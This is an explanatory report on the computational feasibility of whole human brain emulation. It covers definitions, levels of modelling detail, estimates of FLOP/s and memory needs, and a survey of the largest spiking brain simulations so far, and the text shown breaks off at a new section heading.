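# Computational feasibility of simulating human minds at scale

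## What would it mean to simulate a human mind?

Whole brain emulation, which science-fiction writers call uploading, is the idea of copying a brain into software. Nobody has done it with a human brain. Researchers would record the structure of one particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the record and run it. If the model were good enough, it would behave much as the original brain would have.

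The modern discussion goes back to a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned its results into a first roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed what neuroscientists had achieved since then and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. In May 2026, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, estimated that human brain emulation is a few decades away. The institute is a research centre in Seattle that employs one of the 2025 report's authors.

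### The brain in numbers

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, runs on 15 to 25 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. It makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *The restless brain*.

The human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons, the cells that do the signalling, and about 84 billion other cells. Most of these other cells are glia, which support the neurons and supply them with nutrients. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that about 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, at the back of the skull.

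Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons to a study of four male brains and calculated that, with so small a sample, the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. The only other count he found, which used the same method on the brains of five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. This matters little for judging feasibility, because the uncertainty about how much detail is needed to simulate each neuron is far larger.

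Neurons influence one another through synapses, and estimates of the number of synapses vary more than estimates of the number of neurons. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, cites a textbook figure of 100 trillion for the whole brain and another source's figure of 150 trillion for the neocortex alone, so 100 to 200 trillion is a reasonable working range. A typical neuron would then have one or two thousand synapses, though some cortical neurons have tens of thousands.

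At rest, the inside of a neuron is electrically negative relative to its surroundings. Input from other neurons raises or lowers this voltage. When enough input raises it at once, the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the cell's membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage jumps and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike, travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to its terminals, where it triggers the release of a chemical transmitter. The transmitter drifts across a gap of 20 to 40 nanometres and binds to receptors on the next neuron, which open channels that move that neuron's voltage slightly towards or away from its threshold. At a minority of synapses, called electrical synapses, ions instead pass directly across a gap of 2 to 4 nanometres.

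A synapse's weight is how strongly one spike affects the receiving neuron. Weights differ from synapse to synapse and change with activity. This change, called plasticity, is the main basis of learning, so neuroscientists expect a person's memories and skills to be stored largely in the pattern of connections and their weights. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. Neuromodulators such as dopamine act more broadly, changing the responses of many neurons at once.

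*Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives neuron firing rates from 0.15 to 16 spikes a second, with averages between 1.5 and 4, or up to about 350,000 spikes per neuron per day. These figures come largely from animals. If the averages also hold for people, spikes reach synapses between 150 and 800 trillion times a second across the whole brain.

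### Imitating a person and emulating a brain

A computer can copy a person in two ways. A behavioural model imitates what someone says or does without specifying how the brain produced it. An emulation reproduces the behaviour by reproducing the brain's internal causal processes at a stated level of detail. "Simulation" in its broad sense includes both, as well as any cruder computer model of a brain.

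Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in mathematical form. Let the brain have a state *x*, which some rule *f* updates from moment to moment in the light of the input *I*, and let a second rule *g* turn the state into output:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model has its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same input, it gives the same output within some tolerance. To emulate the brain, it must also satisfy *F* = *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. The relabelling lets a number in a computer's memory stand for a voltage in a cell.

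The definition is too demanding if taken strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might well have done, though not necessarily what it actually did.

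Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could learn the author's style and opinions and write convincing new entries. But a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so countless different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

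That last claim is slightly overstated, because people invent memories too, and a faithful emulation would misremember just as its original did, though at least for the same reason. The example is also a thought experiment that deliberately uses little data, and it leaves open how close a behavioural model could come with a much richer record of a person's life.

The literature has no settled definition of "simulation". Zanichelli and colleagues, like Sandberg and Bostrom, reserve the word for models that match outputs without reproducing their causes. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define an emulation as a mechanistic simulation of the whole brain, which makes it one kind of simulation. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* requires a simulated worm to react to a poke as the real worm would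 and to keep behaving like a worm over time. Even close colleagues disagree. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, calls language models "widely successful brain simulation models", while Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay drawn from the same research, denies that they are brain simulators.

What would a model need before anyone should call it an emulation? The 2025 report proposes a lower bound, the "minimal brain emulation". In the summary on its website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the criteria are these:

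- The model covers approximately all the neurons of the brain in question.
- An accurate connectome, down to single synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It distinguishes a diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, each one an electrical unit without shape.
- It runs on the timescale of spikes.

The full report defines "approximately all" as at least 90% of neurons, while the website defines it as 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. This list omits plasticity and neuromodulators, although the authors grade models on both. Passing the test makes a model a candidate but doesn't show that it is any good. The authors treat faithfulness as a separate quantity that researchers have to measure against a living brain.

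Schons, who led the project, sets a stricter standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. It requires neurons divided into several electrically coupled parts (multi-compartment neurons), connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells and a virtual body. A model could meet the report's minimum and still fall well short of this standard, so an announcement of "the first emulation" of some animal will mean little unless we know which standard its makers used.

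### Levels of detail

Both lists reflect a view of how finely a model has to represent the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the full range of detail into eleven levels, adapting a scheme that John Fiala presented at the Oxford workshop.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas as modules, with the wiring common to the species |
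| 3 | Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, with activity as an average over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Level 3 plus spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Level 4 plus ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Level 5 plus concentrations of transmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Level 6 plus concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
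| 8 | States of protein complexes | Level 7 plus the way proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Level 8 plus their location and the inner geometry of the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Level 9 plus the position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Point neurons belong to level 4 and multi-compartment neurons to level 5. Levels further down the table require far more computation but less scientific understanding. Modelling molecules requires an enormous number of simple facts and some well-established physics, whereas working at level 1 requires a theory of how thought works, which nobody has.

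Emulation rests on the hope that a modeller can stop at an intermediate level of detail. Engineers routinely do this when they reproduce an old computer in software. They copy its logic operations and ignore the currents in its transistors, because the logic does not depend on the electrical details. Sandberg and Bostrom call this kind of independence scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it, so their large-scale motion cannot be predicted without tracking the small-scale motion as well.

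It is unclear whether the brain has a level of description that can be simulated accurately without the details beneath it. There is some reason for worry, since stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no such level existed. Most participants at the 2007 workshop thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough, while two were more optimistic and two suspected that a first emulation might need elements of levels 8 or 9. An informal poll of people who chose to attend such a workshop is weak evidence, and the 2025 report still lists the question of which biological details matter among the field's central unsolved problems.

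### Which mind, and how many

"Simulating a human mind" can refer to at least three different goals, and people often mistake progress toward one for progress toward another.

The least demanding goal is to simulate a generic human-like brain, which would sleep, wake, perceive and learn as people do without being anyone in particular. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a species-generic emulation. Its builders could in principle use statistics from many brains, so long as the result behaved like a human.

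Simulating a particular person is harder than simulating a generic human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom ask that an individual emulation resemble its original more than any other brain and keep most of that person's memories and skills. They also ask that someone who knew an animal be able to recognise its emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even genetically identical fruit flies have stable quirks, such as a preference for turning left, so a generic fly model could not predict which way a given fly turns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats reading out the state of one brain as a technical problem largely independent of understanding how brains work in general. Simulating a generic brain would therefore leave most of the work of copying a particular person still to be done.

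A more demanding goal is to simulate a particular person who goes on learning. If a scan captured every connection and weight in someone's brain, but the model then held them fixed, it would at best respond as that person would have on the day of the scan, and it would form no lasting memories. To keep learning and changing as the person might have, the model also needs the rules by which synapses change. Those rules must stay accurate over long periods, because small errors in learning would accumulate. Sandberg and Bostrom require even their generic brain to have a full capacity to learn. The 2025 report grades learning separately, by whether it lasts seconds, days or years.

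None of these targets settles whether the model would be conscious or would be the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom list both as further criteria but set them aside as too poorly understood to test.

"At scale" is also ambiguous. Neuroscientists who speak of human-scale simulation usually mean one model with about as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran such a model at about 1/120 of natural speed. It had 86 billion simplified neurons, but nobody claimed that it thought. Writers on the consequences of emulation tend to mean many minds at once. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that "copyable brains" could have an immense economic impact, and the LessWrong post discusses emulation as a way to "scale trusted human cognition".

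A single brain-sized model has to run across thousands of processors that constantly exchange signals. Once one machine can run one mind, a population of minds could run on separate machines with little contact between them. Each different person would need a separate brain scan, but one scan would be enough for a thousand copies of the same person.

### Three requirements and an assumption

Simulating a human mind takes data, algorithms and hardware. The data are the facts about a brain that determine the model: which neurons connect, how strongly, and how the cells respond. The algorithms extract those facts from raw images and recordings, then update the model from one moment to the next. The hardware has to hold the model in memory and run it at a useful speed.

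Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, and of the local rules that govern each one, could be enough to simulate it, even if nobody understood how the parts produce intelligence. They concede that some understanding is necessary in practice, because researchers have to know which facts to collect and how to tell whether the model works.

The project also assumes that a mind depends on what the brain does, so that anything that carried out the same processes would have the same mind, whatever it was made of. Some philosophers and scientists reject this assumption, but much of the engineering can proceed without it. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation able to fill a person's social role, such as by holding down a job or fooling old friends, would need no strong metaphysical premise. It would still need the brain's relevant activity to be computable,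 and a process that is computable in theory can require far too much computation to run in practice. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) starts from the premise that computers could match the brain in principle, and estimates how much computing power they would need.

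## How much computing would one human brain need?

Engineers usually measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. Published estimates of the speed needed to do the work of a human brain range from about 10¹² FLOP/s (a trillion) to 10²⁸. At the low end, by Carlsmith's figures, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 would be a hundred times faster than necessary. At the high end, the supercomputer El Capitan, which reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024, would be several billion times too slow.

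Most estimates multiply the number of synapses by the average firing rate to get the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second, then multiply that by an assumed amount of computation per arrival. The results vary widely with the assumptions. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey of earlier work, Robert Freitas (1996) assumed 10 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times a second, and arrived at 10¹⁴ bits per second. Bostrom (1998) assumed 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, firing 100 times a second, with 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The two figures also measure somewhat different things, since a bit isn't an operation and an operation isn't necessarily a FLOP.

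A firing rate of 100 per second now looks far too high. Carlsmith relies on Lennie's 2003 calculation of the energy that spikes use. Lennie put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second, and found that sustaining 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore works with 0.1 to 1 spike a second. That is below the averages of 1.5 to 4 that others give, but recordings tend to pick out the most active cells.

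The highest estimates come from counting components smaller than synapses. Tuszynski (2006) treated the proteins in microtubules, the tiny tubes that stiffen a cell, as switches that flip within nanoseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom record his result as 10²⁸ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith records it as 10²¹, so the top of the published range depends on which account is used. The bottom of the range, 10¹², is the low end of Ralph Merkle's 1989 extrapolation from the retina.

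### The 2008 figures and their dates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed for each level of detail separately. For levels 4 to 6, the range that most participants at their workshop favoured, they multiplied the number of parts in the model by the operations each part needs per time step and by the number of steps per second.

| Level | Parts × operations × steps per second | FLOP/s as printed | Year when $1 million buys it (faster / slower trend) |
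|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | 10¹⁵ synapses × 10 × 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 2019 / 2042 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²² | 2033 / 2068 |
| 6, metabolome | 10¹⁸ chemical quantities × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 2044 / 2087 |

The numbers in the first row multiply to 10¹⁹, as Carlsmith also noticed, so the listed total is off by a factor of ten. That error is small compared with the differences between the rows.

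The dates are extrapolated from two trends. The amount of computing a dollar buys grew tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. For a billion-dollar project, the dates are 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the ordinary-computer trend, so hardware for a spiking network should have arrived in 2008 and 2023 respectively.

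The slower trend was about right. In 2008 the Roadrunner supercomputer ran at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost about $100 million. El Capitan runs at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a supercomputer. If El Capitan cost about that much, a dollar bought about 280 times more computing after 16 years, or tenfold more every six and a half years. At that pace, a billion dollars would not buy the 10²² FLOP/s of level 5 until the late 2040s.

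AI chips complicate the comparison because they use shorter numbers, which lets them perform many more operations per second. xAI's original Colossus cluster, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, whereas supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers. Shorter numbers may well be precise enough for simulating a brain. Carlsmith cites estimates of a few bits for a synapse's weight and six or seven for a neuron's voltage, and guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. If these lower-precision operations are counted, existing hardware has passed level 4 and is about a hundredfold short of level 5.

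### Matching the brain without copying it

Carlsmith instead asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task the brain can, whatever method the machine uses. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available for study is made of steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would do the job of that steel. That many bricks would be enough, but the new bridge need not copy the old one and might need far fewer.

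Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and researchers think that the electrical behaviour of its cell body and dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input) carries out a multiplication. A program that only has to match the locust's abilities can multiply two numbers, while an emulation at the level of electrophysiology has to compute the currents that carry out the multiplication.

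Carlsmith considers four ways to estimate the brain's computation and gives most weight to counting the operations needed to model its mechanisms. He takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, multiplies by 0.1 to 1 spike per second, and allows 1 to 100 operations per arriving spike. One operation is enough to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. A hundred allows for complications such as the rise and fall of a spike's effect over some 20 milliseconds, which Sarpeshkar (2010) estimated at 40 operations. The product is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and working out when each neuron fires takes about the same amount again. Learning might only double the total, if the brain's method takes about as much computation as the one engineers use to train artificial neural networks.

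This method's weak point is that neuroscientists don't know what most brain circuits do, so they can't check whether a simplified neuron still performs its function. Carlsmith spoke to more than 30 experts, but concedes that the way he found them probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

A second method starts from a part of the brain whose function machines can already reproduce, and scales up. Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs 10⁹ calculations per second to do what the retina does, and scaled this to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Eric Drexler compared the brain with deep learning systems for vision, speech and translation, and concluded in 2019 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is sufficient. But the retina may be a poor sample of the brain, and recent neural-network models of its cells need much more computation than Moravec's figure implies. For the visual cortex, nobody can say exactly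 which function a machine would have to reproduce. Carlsmith treats these estimates as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

The brain's energy use suggests an upper bound on the computing required. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature. In 2016, Anders Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by this minimum and got at most 1.6 × 10²² erasures per second. He used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, but the value at body temperature is closer to 3 × 10⁻²¹, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10²¹. The limit applies only indirectly to a computer simulating the brain, because a physical process that erases few bits may still take many operations to imitate. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

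The remaining method estimates the brain's computing capacity from its internal communication. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many signals per second pass along the brain's connections, then looked at how much arithmetic a few existing computers do for each signal passed between their parts. If the brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to signals, its capacity is equivalent to between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. There is no obvious reason why it should, and Carlsmith includes the method mainly to prompt further work.

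Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's abilities, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He presents these as personal degrees of confidence. They don't estimate the computing needed to emulate a brain, so people who quote 10¹⁵ for that purpose are misusing the number.

### What a neuron costs

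The price of an emulation depends on how its makers model neurons and synapses. The cheapest common model that produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a single changing quantity, its voltage *V*:

*V*(*t*+1) = *V*(*t*) + *k*(*V*₀ − *V*(*t*)) + *I*(*t*)

At each step, the voltage leaks a fraction *k* of the way back to its resting value *V*₀, and the input *I* raises or lowers it. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Each step takes five operations: one subtraction, one multiplication, two additions and one comparison.

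Eugene Izhikevich devised a model that adds a second quantity to represent the neuron's recovery after firing. It needs 13 operations per millisecond. In a comparison he published in 2004, it reproduced 21 features of real neurons' behaviour, against 3 for the plain integrate-and-fire model. He was evaluating his own model, but it does show that much richer behaviour can be simulated with little computation.

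The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model simulates the biophysics of a neuron. It computes how far the channels for different ions are open and how much current flows through them, which takes 120 operations for every tenth of a millisecond simulated. A multi-compartment model repeats this for each section of the neuron and also computes the currents between sections. Molecular dynamics, the most detailed of these methods, tracks the position and movement of individual molecules in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second.

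| Model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | 6,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 12 million | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Every molecule | about 10²⁹ | 10⁴³ |

The last row is Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, and the others scale up Izhikevich's counts. His counts leave out the synapses and are based on time steps of one millisecond for the two simplest models. Some studies of integrate-and-fire networks have needed steps a thousand times shorter to get the timing between neurons right.

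Carlsmith regards the number of compartments a neuron needs as probably the largest uncertainty about how much computing it takes to determine when neurons fire. The best evidence for a high number comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a very detailed model of a single cortical neuron. They needed a network seven layers deep, which would run at about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Giving each of the brain's neurons such a network would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the detailed model, a network with a single small hidden layer was enough, so the complexity seems to come from that receptor. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that their result is an upper bound. A better search might find a smaller network, and theirs predicted the model's voltage and spikes to the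 millisecond, which the brain may not require.

Dario Amodei, an adviser to the funder of Carlsmith's report, argued, however, that the number of extra calculations in dendrites can't exceed the number of inputs, because dendrites branch like a tree and each branch can combine only the inputs that arrive on it. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up and applying one threshold-like function takes about 1,010 operations. If ten branches each apply such a function to their own 100 inputs before passing the result on, the total rises to only 1,120. In the worst case, it is about eleven times the original 1,010.

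That reassurance holds only if the program computes every synapse at every step. If it computes a synapse only when a spike arrives, the synapses need so little computing that updating a hundred dendritic sections every millisecond could multiply the total a hundredfold.

### The same brain, counted twice

Zanichelli and colleagues chose two reference models for simulating a whole brain. In the simpler one, leaky integrate-and-fire neurons connect through synapses whose response to a spike rises and fades along a fixed curve. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments, and its synapses strengthen or weaken briefly after use as their supply of transmitter runs down and recovers. A typical such simulation updates each neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. On that basis, they judged that simulating a human brain would require a large cluster, but not one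 more powerful than Colossus, which implies no more than about 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

A rough calculation shows where a figure of that size comes from. Suppose that a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and that updating a synapse takes ten operations:

10¹⁴ synapses × 10,000 steps per second × 10 operations per step = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

Now suppose that the program leaves each synapse alone until a spike arrives, and that neurons fire once a second on average:

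10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second × 10 operations per spike = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Both lines describe the same brain with the same model of the synapse. The answers differ by four orders of magnitude because there are 10,000 time steps for every spike, at an average of one spike per second. At four spikes per second the ratio would be 2,500, and at 0.1 it would be 100,000. Carlsmith counts spikes and the 2008 roadmap counts time steps, which accounts for much of the gap between his 10¹⁵ and the roadmap's figure for a spiking network.

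In simple models, a program can skip the time between spikes without losing accuracy. If a synapse does not change between spikes, there is nothing to compute, and if its state decays along a known curve, the program can calculate the current value when the next spike arrives. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are harder to treat this way because their voltages and ion channels influence one another continuously.

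Total computation falls by a smaller factor than synaptic computation because the neurons still need updating. At five operations per step and 10,000 steps per second, 100 billion integrate-and-fire neurons need 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than the synapses now need. The total falls from about 10¹⁹ to 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a factor of roughly 1,700. With five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron, the neurons need 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by Izhikevich's counts, and the total falls less than twentyfold. Zanichelli and colleagues, who count operations by a different paper's method, still find a drop of several orders of magnitude in that case.

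Updating neurons only when spikes arrive wouldn't necessarily help either. As Sandberg and Bostrom explain, a neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets 10,000 inputs per second, as many as there are time steps. The program must also queue the spikes that have yet to arrive. A sensible compromise is to update neurons at every time step and synapses only when spikes arrive, as Ananthanarayanan and colleagues did in a large simulation in 2009. Most software for graphics processors still lacks good support for this.

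Estimators usually ignore the computing needed to simulate a body and its surroundings, but it matters at the low end of these totals. Sandberg and Bostrom put a simulated body at around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and convincing surroundings for all the senses at several times that, and dismissed both as a tiny fraction of the brain's own requirement. They are if the brain needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but if it needs only 10¹⁵, they would add half as much again. None of the totals includes the work of fitting the model to a brain, for which Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable general estimate.

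### Why memory is now the tighter limit

Running a brain model more slowly reduces the number of operations it needs per second, but not the amount of memory, most of which is used to store synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 8 bytes for each synapse in a spiking network, 4 to record which neuron it connects to and 4 for its weight and other changing quantities. At that size, 10¹⁴ synapses need 0.8 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the 10¹⁵ synapses they assumed need 8 petabytes. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, which is enough for the lower synapse count but not the higher one.

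Eight bytes is also a little low. Four bytes can label only 4.3 billion neurons, so identifying one of 86 billion directly takes at least five. For a detailed compartment model, the 2008 table gives 10 petabytes. The 2025 report repeats a much larger figure from the same roadmap, 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, but it looks like a misprint. The stated inputs, 10¹⁵ compartments at 14 bytes each, multiply to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14 petabytes.

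In 2008 the authors expected memory to be an easier problem than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues now say the opposite for brains of mammalian size. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while the speed at which chips can read their memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years that compounds to about 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory access and 29-fold for the links. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. El Capitan does about 42,000 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

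Moving data is a serious problem for brain models because they do so little computation with each number they fetch. In the worked example, the processor reads 8 bytes and performs ten operations on them before moving to another synapse. Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second would mean reading 8 × 10¹⁸ bytes each second. Updating synapses only when a spike arrives cuts this to about 8 × 10¹⁴, but the reads are then scattered, because one neuron's spike can affect thousands of others whose data may be on different chips. A real brain avoids much of this traffic because each synapse stores its own weight.

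Spike-driven simulation reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed to store the brain. El Capitan has about 3 bytes of fast memory for every 1,000 FLOP/s. A machine with those proportions and just enough memory for 0.8 petabytes of synapses would run at about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, some 40 times what the spike-driven brain with simple neurons needs. Memory, rather than arithmetic, would therefore determine the machine's size. Izhikevich once avoided the storage problem by having his program regenerate the connections whenever it needed them, but that works only when the wiring follows a formula. An emulation of a particular person has to store that person's actual connections and weights.

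Learning could make the shortage worse. Neither of the 2025 reference points includes the lasting changes in synapses that long-term memory needs. Some theorists think a synapse must track several hidden quantities, changing at different speeds, to keep learning without overwriting what it already holds. Carlsmith describes one artificial network that took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run with 30 such quantities added to each synapse. But storing 30 quantities of 4 bytes each for every one of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 12 petabytes, more than twice the fast memory of El Capitan.

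## What have the largest brain simulations achieved?

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a biologically detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) described its computer as four boxes the size of refrigerators that could perform 22.8 trillion operations per second. A single Nvidia H100 processor is now faster. The project's first model simulated 10,000 neurons (Kastrenakes, *Simulating the brain with a supercomputer*).

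In *Scientific American*, Markram (2012) raised the prospect of a digital model of a whole brain by 2020. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project for a grant of about a billion euros. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported that he had claimed for years that he could simulate a human brain within a decade, and that many neuroscientists were in an uproar about it. But he told Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain* that the finished model would still have to learn to sense, act and make decisions, and would learn in slow motion even on a machine performing a billion billion calculations per second.

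In 2015 Markram and his colleagues published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from rat cortex. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain, but it helped to fund NEST, a program for simulating large networks of point neurons. EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* reports that NEST's code is now part of a standard test of processor speed.

Other groups reached far larger numbers by simplifying the neurons. Modha (2007) described an IBM simulation of 8 million neurons, the number in half a mouse cortex, and about 50 billion synapses. It took ten seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) reported a much larger IBM run on 147,456 processors. Dice's *Supercomputer Launches World’s Largest Neuronal Network Simulation* (2013) covered a run on Japan's K computer that supposedly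 represented 1% of the brain's network. The two later networks each had roughly ten trillion synapses. The percentages differ mainly because the two teams assumed different totals for the brain, so such percentages are a poor way to compare simulations.

### The recent runs

The table below compares the main recent projects. The real-time factor is the computing time divided by the simulated time, so a factor above 1 means the simulation runs slower than a real brain.

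| Project | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Neuron model | Real-time factor | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan digital brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | Point | 65 to 119 | Human brain scans, filled in statistically |
| Mouse cortex | About 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Multi-compartment | About 32 | Atlases of mouse cell types and connections |
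| Jülich, macaque visual cortex | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 graphics processors | Point | About 15 | Macaque anatomy, filled in statistically |
| Jülich, plan for JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER | Point | Projection only | Random |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Point | Not stated | Human brain scans, filled in statistically |

The Fudan model runs more slowly when its neurons fire more often, because it has more spikes to deliver. *Digital Twin Brain*, the team's paper, reports that each simulated second took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 seconds at about 15, and 118.8 seconds at about 30, the highest rate. All three rates are well above the averages usually given for real neurons, so a network with realistic activity might run somewhat faster.

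The mouse model, built by the Allen Institute with Japanese colleagues, has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the LineShine model but represents each one as a branching tree of compartments. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) gives its real-time factor as 32. Each of Fugaku's nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) handled about 60 of these neurons on average, while a LineShine node handled 4.7 million point neurons. LineShine's nodes are about 36 times faster, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

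The Jülich Research Centre in Germany plans a brain-scale simulation but hasn't yet reported running one. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran at most 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. To estimate what larger machines could hold, they had four processors each build their share of a much bigger network without the rest of it. This tests memory use and construction time, but no spikes travel through the network. Tangermann overstates this work in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writing that Jülich's researchers had demonstrated a network on the JUPITER supercomputer matching the 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections of the human cortex.

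Even the projected network may fall short of a human cortex. Golosio and colleagues equate 35 trillion connections with about 10% of those in the cortex, and by that estimate the network's 100 trillion would be less than a third. In June 2026, NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* presented four projects running on JUPITER, and the one brain project was a map of the brain's cells.

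CerebroSim, which a team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou described in September 2026, is the largest of these runs by number of synapses. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main stage took about 2,900 seconds to compute, but doesn't state how much brain time that stage covered. If it covered a minute, the simulation ran about 48 times slower than real time, and if it covered ten seconds, about 290 times slower. Without knowing the brain time covered, nobody can say whether CerebroSim is faster or slower than the Fudan model.

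### How the programs work

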